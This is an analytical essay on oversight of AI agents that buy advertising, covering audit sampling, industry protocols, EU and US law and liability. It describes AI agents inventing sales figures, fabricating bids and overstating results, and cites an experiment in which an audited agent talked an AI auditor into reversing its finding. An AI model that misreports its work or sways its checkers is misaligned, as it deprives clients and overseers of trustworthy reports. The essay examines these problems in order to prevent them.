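Some supposed limits on agents are only instructions. In *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, Brinsa (2026) cites Elizabeth Harden of the agency group WPP Media, who says humans should be in the loop for every task. He believes she means it but asks whether the software enforces it. The owner can easily test a spending limit by telling the agent to place an order above it and seeing whether the buying platform rejects the order. Agencies are also building audit logs and daily caps on the tokens their agents use, according to Rijo (2026), in *AI agents now buy media, so agencies are metering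 them*. A token cap controls computing costs, so it protects the advertising budget only indirectly.

Human approval becomes a weaker check as agents do more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents act faster than people can meaningfully review their actions. If the shop's agent makes 500 changes a day and each takes two minutes to check, reviewing one day's changes takes nearly 17 hours. The owner could review only large orders, but would still rely on the agent's account of what earlier orders achieved. If that account is false, even a careful owner may approve a bad purchase.

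Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, also argue that agents need more than a human in the loop, and treat auditing after the event as separate from monitoring and steering an agent while it works. But the practices support one another. For example, capping a new operator's first campaign at $25,000 reduces the value of an 8% overstatement from $8,000 to $2,000, and the penalty needed at a 5% audit rate from $200,000 to $50,000.

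### Whether cheap automated checks make sampling unnecessary

Software can compare millions of records for very little money. Once the shop has the logs, it should therefore match identifiers and add up invoices for every row in every campaign, instead of checking only 299. With 80% detection, the necessary penalty then falls to $10,000.

Checking every record does not make the software better at recognising a particular kind of falsehood. If a program accepts invented impressions whenever they have a valid identifier, it will accept all of them in every campaign. An operator that discovers this can exploit it without risk. The owner can find such gaps only by applying a different and usually more expensive check to some of the records the program passed. If 1% of the passed records are false and the second check can recognise them, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at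 least one.

AI models can read contracts and messages that simple programs cannot, but they make mistakes that an audited agent could encourage. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) tested models as auditors of trading records. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.3% on average and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0%, but models remained fragile when claims were worded adversarially. Newer models may do better. In an experiment described in Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an AI auditor first found that the evidence did not fully support a certification, then changed its verdict to compliant in one in eight cases after the audited agent replied. An operator should be able to contest a finding, but a person should judge the operator's reply against the records.

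False alarms also limit how much automation saves. A program that wrongly flags 0.1% of 10 million accurate records produces 10,000 false alarms, far more than a person can investigate. The verifier can check a random sample of the flagged records to estimate how many are actually false, and a separate sample of the rest to estimate how many false records the program missed.

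## Who should set and enforce the rules for buying agents

The chair shop can write audit rights and penalties into its contract with the agency that runs its agent. It is too small to negotiate such terms with Meta or Amazon, so with those companies it depends on rules that somebody else writes and enforces.

Several bodies could set and enforce rules for buying agents. The Media Rating Council accredits measurement services, and technical groups write the protocols through which agents trade. Large buyers and ad platforms can set conditions for their business partners. Legislatures can impose duties that companies would not accept voluntarily. The table compares what each body can compel, which of the four claims in the agent's report (delivery, exposure, attributed sales and causation) its rules cover, who funds it, and the penalty for breaking its rules.

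| Rule-maker | What it can compel | Claims it reaches | Who pays | What an offender faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Rating Council | Audits of services that volunteer | Potentially all four, under separate standards | Members; services pay for their audits | Loss of accreditation |
| IAB Tech Lab and the AdCP group | Message formats, for companies that adopt them | Delivery, with some terms on exposure | Member companies | At most, loss of a badge or listing |
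| WPP Media, a large buyer | Conditions for selling to its clients | Unclear until it publishes its standard | WPP | Loss of WPP's business |
| Ad platforms | Conditions for using their tools | Whatever the platform chooses | The platform | Loss of access |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Data from the largest platforms | Delivery, exposure and probably attributed sales | Taxpayers | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
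| European Media Freedom Act, Article 24 | Disclosure and yearly audits of audience measurement | Exposure | Taxpayers | Depends on national authorities |
| US deception law and private suits | Compensation or changed conduct, after the event | Any of the four | Taxpayers, or the parties and their lawyers | Court orders and damages |

None of these requires an agency to have its agent's report checked before a client relies on it.

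### The Media Rating Council's guidance on AI

In July 2026, the Media Rating Council issued guidance on AI that groups rules from seven of its existing standards and guidelines under nine principles: explainability, compliance, fairness, transparency, security, data protection, reliability, accountability and adaptability. The guidance added no new requirements, and the council's auditors already apply the rules.

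The principles are too general to settle a dispute, but the rules under them are more specific. The council interprets these rules as requiring a measurement service to test and disclose a new AI model before using it, and to disclose error rates or confidence intervals for the model's results. If a verifier uses AI to look for bots among the shop's 9.2 million impressions, the owner can therefore ask how often the model misses a bot and how often it mistakes a person for one.

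These rules apply to companies that measure advertising and have volunteered for an audit. They don't cover an agency's buying agent, even when the agent's report quotes an accredited service.

The council's list of subjects for new standards includes "seller operated buying agents". The list groups them under transparency, along with AI-run auctions and risks such as algorithmic collusion, in which pricing software learns to keep prices high without any agreement between its owners. A transparency standard would probably require Amazon to explain how its agent chooses ads, but not to prove what the ads achieved. The council did not name agency-run agents, although a broader entry on AI workflows for buying, selling and measurement could include them.

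Neither kind of agent will have a finished standard soon, because the council's first drafts are not due until 2027 and it must then settle the final text before auditors can use it. Rijo's list of the topics the council announced in November does not mention buying agents, but they may come under model governance or auction transparency, which are both on the list.

Until then, as Radio Ink's *MRC Moves to Set AI Standards for Audio Measurement* (2026) points out, the people who use measurement bear part of the burden. The council suggests questions they can ask suppliers, such as where AI enters the buying or reporting process, what its developers treated as the truth when they built the model, and how often they update it. The chair shop's owner could ask the agency which figures in the report a model produced and which ones ordinary software copied from a seller. The owner would then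 know which figures to check first, though the answer would not prove any of them correct.

A certificate of good AI practice is easier to get than proof of results, and advertisers should not mistake one for the other. ABC UK's *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media* announces a certification to help media and advertising organisations show that they use AI responsibly. ABC audits British media, and AAM is the American body that grew out of the circulation bureau of 1914. An agency could follow every practice such a scheme recommends and still report a false ROAS to the chair shop.

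### Two rival protocols

Digiday's *AdCP vs. IAB Tech Lab* describes a dispute between IAB Tech Lab, which adapts existing advertising standards for AI agents, and the group behind AdCP, which writes new ones for them. IAB Tech Lab's framework, AAMP, builds closely on OpenRTB, the format in which exchanges and buying platforms already trade bids. Existing tools for targeting and for limiting how often a person sees an ad therefore carry over, but developers have to understand the older system. AdCP describes what has to happen and leaves each company to carry it out with its own software.

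The two groups also disagree about who should be in charge. "What we don't need is another industry trade group," IAB Tech Lab's chief executive, Anthony Katsur, told The Current. The Current's *IAB Tech Lab announces an agentic roadmap* (2026) reports that his organisation's January plan for agents left out AdCP, and that he warned multiple new standards would create fragmentation. AdCP now belongs to AgenticAdvertising.Org, a trade association whose non-profit status is pending. AdCP's code repository describes four equally weighted voting classes: brands, agencies, publishers and technology providers. This gives brands a bigger say than many trade bodies would, but the other three classes contain the companies whose reports a verification rule would check.

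Some people in the industry hoped to use AdCP for planning a campaign and AAMP for the moment of each sale. IAB Tech Lab's chief operating officer, Shailley Singh, rejected that division in August and listed 13 functions that both cover, as Rijo (2026) reports in *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says*. Jochen Schlosser of Adform, which sells software to both buyers and sellers of ads, agreed a month later that the two do largely the same job.

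Rijo (2026) reports in *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale* that Schlosser also said very little money passes through either. He estimated that custom connections to selling platforms take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 on a shared standard. If each protocol took 50 days, supporting both would take 100, still far less than building custom connections. The rivalry wastes engineers' time, but it matters less to the chair shop than whether either protocol helps anyone check results.

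Neither verifies results itself, though AdCP has several features that would make verification easier. According to AdCP's *Release notes*, a buyer of guaranteed ad space can propose which company's count to use for billing, how much invalid traffic is acceptable and what share of the ads must be viewable. The seller can accept, refuse or adjust these terms. Suppose the shop's publisher agreed to bill by a verifier's count, and the verifier counted 9.2 million impressions where the publisher counted 10 million. At a $10 CPM, the shop would pay $92,000 instead of $100,000.

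Sellers can also send their reports to cloud storage that the buyer provides. If the owner controls the storage account, the agent cannot edit the sellers' figures before the owner sees them. Another rule is meant to stop agents from overcounting reach, the number of different people who saw an ad. If the same 100,000 people see the chair ad every day for a week, an agent that adds up the daily figures will report a reach of 700,000. In version 3.1, sellers can state the period each figure covers, and buyers must not add figures together if the seller does not state the period.

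The "AdCP Verified" badge gives advertisers less assurance than its name suggests. Under version 3.0, a company could award itself the badge by publishing the output of a passed test. From version 3.1, companies receive it through public test runs. The tests check that software follows the protocol, for example by refusing requests from unidentified senders and by not placing an order twice when the same request arrives twice. A sales agent could pass every test and still misreport what it delivered, as could an agent in IAB Tech Lab's registry.

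IAB Tech Lab has come closer to a rule against invented numbers. PPC Land's *AAMP 2.3 blocks AI agents from inventing ad prices* describes a new field that records where a price came from, meant to stop buying agents from fabricating bids when they have no market data. A similar label would suit each figure in a campaign report, showing whether it came from the order book, a seller's log or an estimate. An agent could attach a false label, but the owner would know which record to check it against.

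### Large buyers and large sellers

A big enough buyer can enforce a rule by refusing to buy from companies that ignore it. In June 2026 WPP Media, the media-buying arm of the agency group WPP, announced that it was developing a standard for agents that buy television and video advertising. MediaPost's *WPP Media Unveils Prototype For New 'Buyer Agent' Standard* names Comcast, Disney, Fox, NBCUniversal, Netflix and Paramount among the partners in the project, along with IAB Tech Lab. WPP planned to move from early tests to large-scale use within six to nine months and to propose a formal standard in early 2027.

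The planned rules cover how WPP's agent and the sellers' agents communicate, validate transactions and escalate decisions. EMARKETER's *Agentic ad buying takes shape as standards and expectations emerge* (2026) adds the aim of protecting sensitive information that advertisers share with agents. Both are useful, but a false report can arise later, when the agency tells its client what the campaign achieved. WPP would also be writing the rules for its own agent, and MediaPost names no advertiser among the partners. WPP Media's chief executive, Brian Lesser, promises a strategy "designed to operate in our clients' interests". Clients would have more reason to believe him if the final standard gave them a right to the sellers' records.

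Omnicom, one of WPP's competitors, instead took its project for clearer auction rules to the Media Rating Council, and Omnicom Media lists TikTok, Disney and The Trade Desk among the companies that helped shape the result. Omnicom pushed for the rules, but the council, which has other members, decided the wording. WPP could do the same with its agent standard, which would give smaller advertisers some influence over it through their trade associations.

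Ad platforms can impose rules on agents faster than anyone else, because agents need access to the platforms to buy ads. Google's badge for agencies shows what a seller of ads may choose to reward. To earn it, agencies have had to manage at least $10,000 of spending over 90 days and keep an optimisation score of at least 70%, which they can raise by either applying or dismissing Google's recommendations. Neither condition tests whether an agency tells its clients the truth, so if platforms certified buying agents in the same way, they would be selecting for agents that spend money, whether or not those agents report their results honestly.

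A platform could still help by requiring agents to copy its figures accurately, since it can compare an agent's report with its own log with very little effort. The requirement would catch an agent that reported 2,000 sales when the platform had credited 1,500, but it would not catch overcounting by the platform itself.

### European law

The EU's Digital Markets Act gives advertisers rights that no voluntary scheme offers. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission has designated. In 2023 the Commission designated the advertising services of Google, Amazon and Meta, and in 2024 it decided not to designate those of TikTok and X.

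Under Article 5(9) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper must tell advertisers on request, daily and free of charge, what they paid for each ad and which metrics the price was based on. Under Article 6(8), it must give them access to its measuring tools and the data they need for their own independent verification, including non-aggregated data. Advertisers can authorise a third party to receive all of this.

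Suppose the chair shop were in Dublin and its agent had spent the whole budget on Meta. A verifier could collect the data directly from Meta and would quickly find out if the agent had changed the totals. Unaggregated data could also expose a faulty formula. With a record of every view, an advertiser could have worked out average watch time and seen that Facebook had divided by the wrong number. But the records would still be Meta's own, and the verifier would have no outside log to compare them with.

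The Act probably does not require platforms to provide what advertisers need to measure whether ads caused sales. It entitles advertisers to tools and data, but estimating incremental sales requires a holdout, a random group of users who are not shown the ads, and the Act does not require platforms to create one. It also places no duty on agencies, software vendors or smaller platforms. It applies directly to a buying agent's report only if a gatekeeper runs the agent, and even then it mainly helps the advertiser check the report afterwards.

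Gatekeepers have had to comply since March 2024, but the first penalties show little about how the Commission will treat advertisers' data. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million over its app store rules and Meta €200 million over the choice it gave users about their personal data. Meta's fine was less than 0.2% of its revenue for the previous year, while the maximum is 10%. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising exchange, but it did so under general competition law.

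Since August 2025, Article 24 of the European Media Freedom Act has required companies that measure audiences by their own methods, rather than by agreed industry standards, to explain those methods to advertisers free of charge and have them independently audited every year. This is close to compulsory accreditation. The article seems to cover estimates such as Meta's Potential Reach, because the Act applies to counts of people on online platforms that are used to make advertising decisions. It does not cover sales figures, so it excludes most of what the chair shop's agent reports. The article also sets no fines of its own.

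More disclosure may help some companies much more than others. In *EU Audience Measurement Regulation*, Van Drunen, Dodds and colleagues (2026) warn that the new rules' focus on transparency may worsen inequalities of power among media companies and between the media and platforms. Advertisers could face a similar problem, because a multinational can hire analysts to study unaggregated data, while the owner of a chair shop may not know what to ask for. The right to authorise a third party helps small advertisers only if a verifier will do the work at a price they can afford.

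### American law

The United States has no general equivalent of the European right to advertising data. The main federal law is the ban on deceptive practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. A false campaign report that misled clients into spending more could violate the ban. But only the FTC can bring a case under that law, and it has to choose among complaints from the whole economy. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and a Supreme Court decision in 2021 took away its main way of recovering money for victims.

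In 2025 the FTC ordered Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, to stop making accuracy claims without evidence. The FTC said that independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general content. A vendor that advertised its buying agent's reports as "98% accurate" would risk a similar order, but such an order would not help a client who had received one wrong report.

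In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the suppression of accuracy in AI systems, but it has little to do with campaign reports. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BCLP, describes the proposal as concerned with politically motivated steering and emphasizing its disclosure to consumers. A policy statement is also normally the least binding form of agency guidance.

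Advertisers can sue, and a court can compel evidence that an accreditor would keep confidential, such as Facebook's source code in the watch-time case. But Facebook settled that case for about five hours of its 2019 revenue, and the dispute over Potential Reach has not yet gone before a jury. Federal false advertising law lets competitors sue, as DoubleVerify sued Adalytics, but generally not misled customers. For a shop that has lost a few thousand dollars, a clear contract is more useful than any of these options.

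### Voluntary rules or legal duties

The best argument for leaving the rules to the industry is that the details are technical and change quickly. A legislature is unlikely to write a sensible rule about adding up daily reach, and any such rule would probably come late. AdCP's developers plan small fixes every month and larger releases every quarter. The Digital Markets Act's duties first applied to gatekeepers more than three years after the European Commission proposed the law in December 2020.

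Supporters of legal duties can answer that companies agree quickly on message formats because everyone gains from them. Rules that expose a member's mistakes take longer, and members who would lose from such rules have a reason to delay them. The Media Rating Council took about seven years to restrict the misleading use of "brand safety", and it has already postponed its first AI drafts.

Voluntary schemes also leave out anyone who declines to join. Google reportedly stayed out of the working group on auction standards. PPC Land's *Ad tech industry debates agentic AI protocol amid transparency concerns* quotes an early critic of AdCP who noted that Google, The Trade Desk and Amazon had not signed up to the protocol. The industry replies that buyers can make membership a condition of doing business, as many television contracts do with accredited ratings. That works for a buyer as large as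 WPP, but not for a chair shop that depends on one platform.

A law can also fail. The advertising duties in the Digital Markets Act cover three companies, but not agencies. A wider law could hurt small agencies more than the platforms it was meant to discipline. If every operator of a buying agent needed an audit as expensive as the council's, small agencies would have to close or hand the work to a platform, which would then assess its own results more often than before.

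The threat of a law can make a voluntary scheme work, as it did when congressional hearings led broadcasters to set up what became the Media Rating Council. But a weak voluntary scheme can also persuade legislators that they don't need to act.

The case for a law is strongest on the closed platforms, where an advertiser has no bargaining power and no second record. A short statute could require these platforms to release unaggregated data to a verifier and to run a holdout whose groups and sales data the advertiser controls. It could leave bodies such as the council to define an impression or a valid view. On the open web, the shop can change agencies and match several companies' logs, so accreditation and a good contract can probably provide most of the protection it needs. A modest legal duty to keep records and hand them to the client would still help, since contracts and audits are of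 little use without records.

### Who answers for the agent's report

Suppose an agency runs the chair shop's agent on another company's AI model and buys the ads on a platform. The report credits 2,000 sales to the ads, but the order book supports only 1,500. The shop, the agency, the AI company or the platform could have caused the difference.

| Cause | Who could most easily have prevented it | Where the evidence lies |
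|---|---|---|
| The owner never said which attribution window to use | The shop | The brief |
| The agency told the agent to use 30 days and not to mention it | The agency | The agent's instructions |
| The model invented sales for days when its data request failed | The agency or the model's developer | The log of failed requests |
| The platform credited some sales twice | The platform | The shop's order book and the platform's records |

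The operator should be liable to the advertiser for every figure in the report, and then recover what it pays from whoever supplied the faulty part. The operator chose the model, wrote its instructions and could have used ordinary software to copy the numbers. If each company were liable only for its own part, the advertiser would have to prove the cause before anyone paid, even though the agency and the platform hold most of the evidence. The advertiser should bear the loss only where its own brief or data caused the error.

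An agency can reasonably object to guaranteeing a platform's count, since it can't see inside the platform. It can instead label the figure as the platform's own and promise only that it has copied the figure correctly, so the owner knows that nobody has verified it. An agency that presents the figure as its own finding should have to guarantee it.

The agency may have difficulty recovering money from the developer. Suppose the false report leads the shop to spend another $20,000 on ads that earn nothing, and the agency compensates the shop in full. If the developer's terms cap its liability at the $300 the agency paid for the model that month, the agency loses at least $19,700. That is a strong reason to test a model before trusting it with clients' reports, and a reason for a small agency to raise its prices or buy insurance.

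Operators are unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that the chatbot on its website was responsible for giving a customer wrong information about a refund. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning fits an agency that sends clients reports written by its AI agent.

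Good records make it easier to divide the loss afterwards. AdCP logs who proposed a purchase and who approved it, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Ad Context Protocol (AdCP)*. It also records whether the check on a purchase could block the order or only give advice, according to the AdCP notes. If the check could only give advice, the agency cannot claim it had a working safeguard.

The owner's approval in that log should not automatically shift the blame to the shop. If the owner approved a $20,000 order because the agent had reported a ROAS of 4 when the record supported 3, the owner agreed based on false information. The log would show only that the owner clicked "approve", so the agency should also have to keep a copy of what the agent told the owner before the approval.
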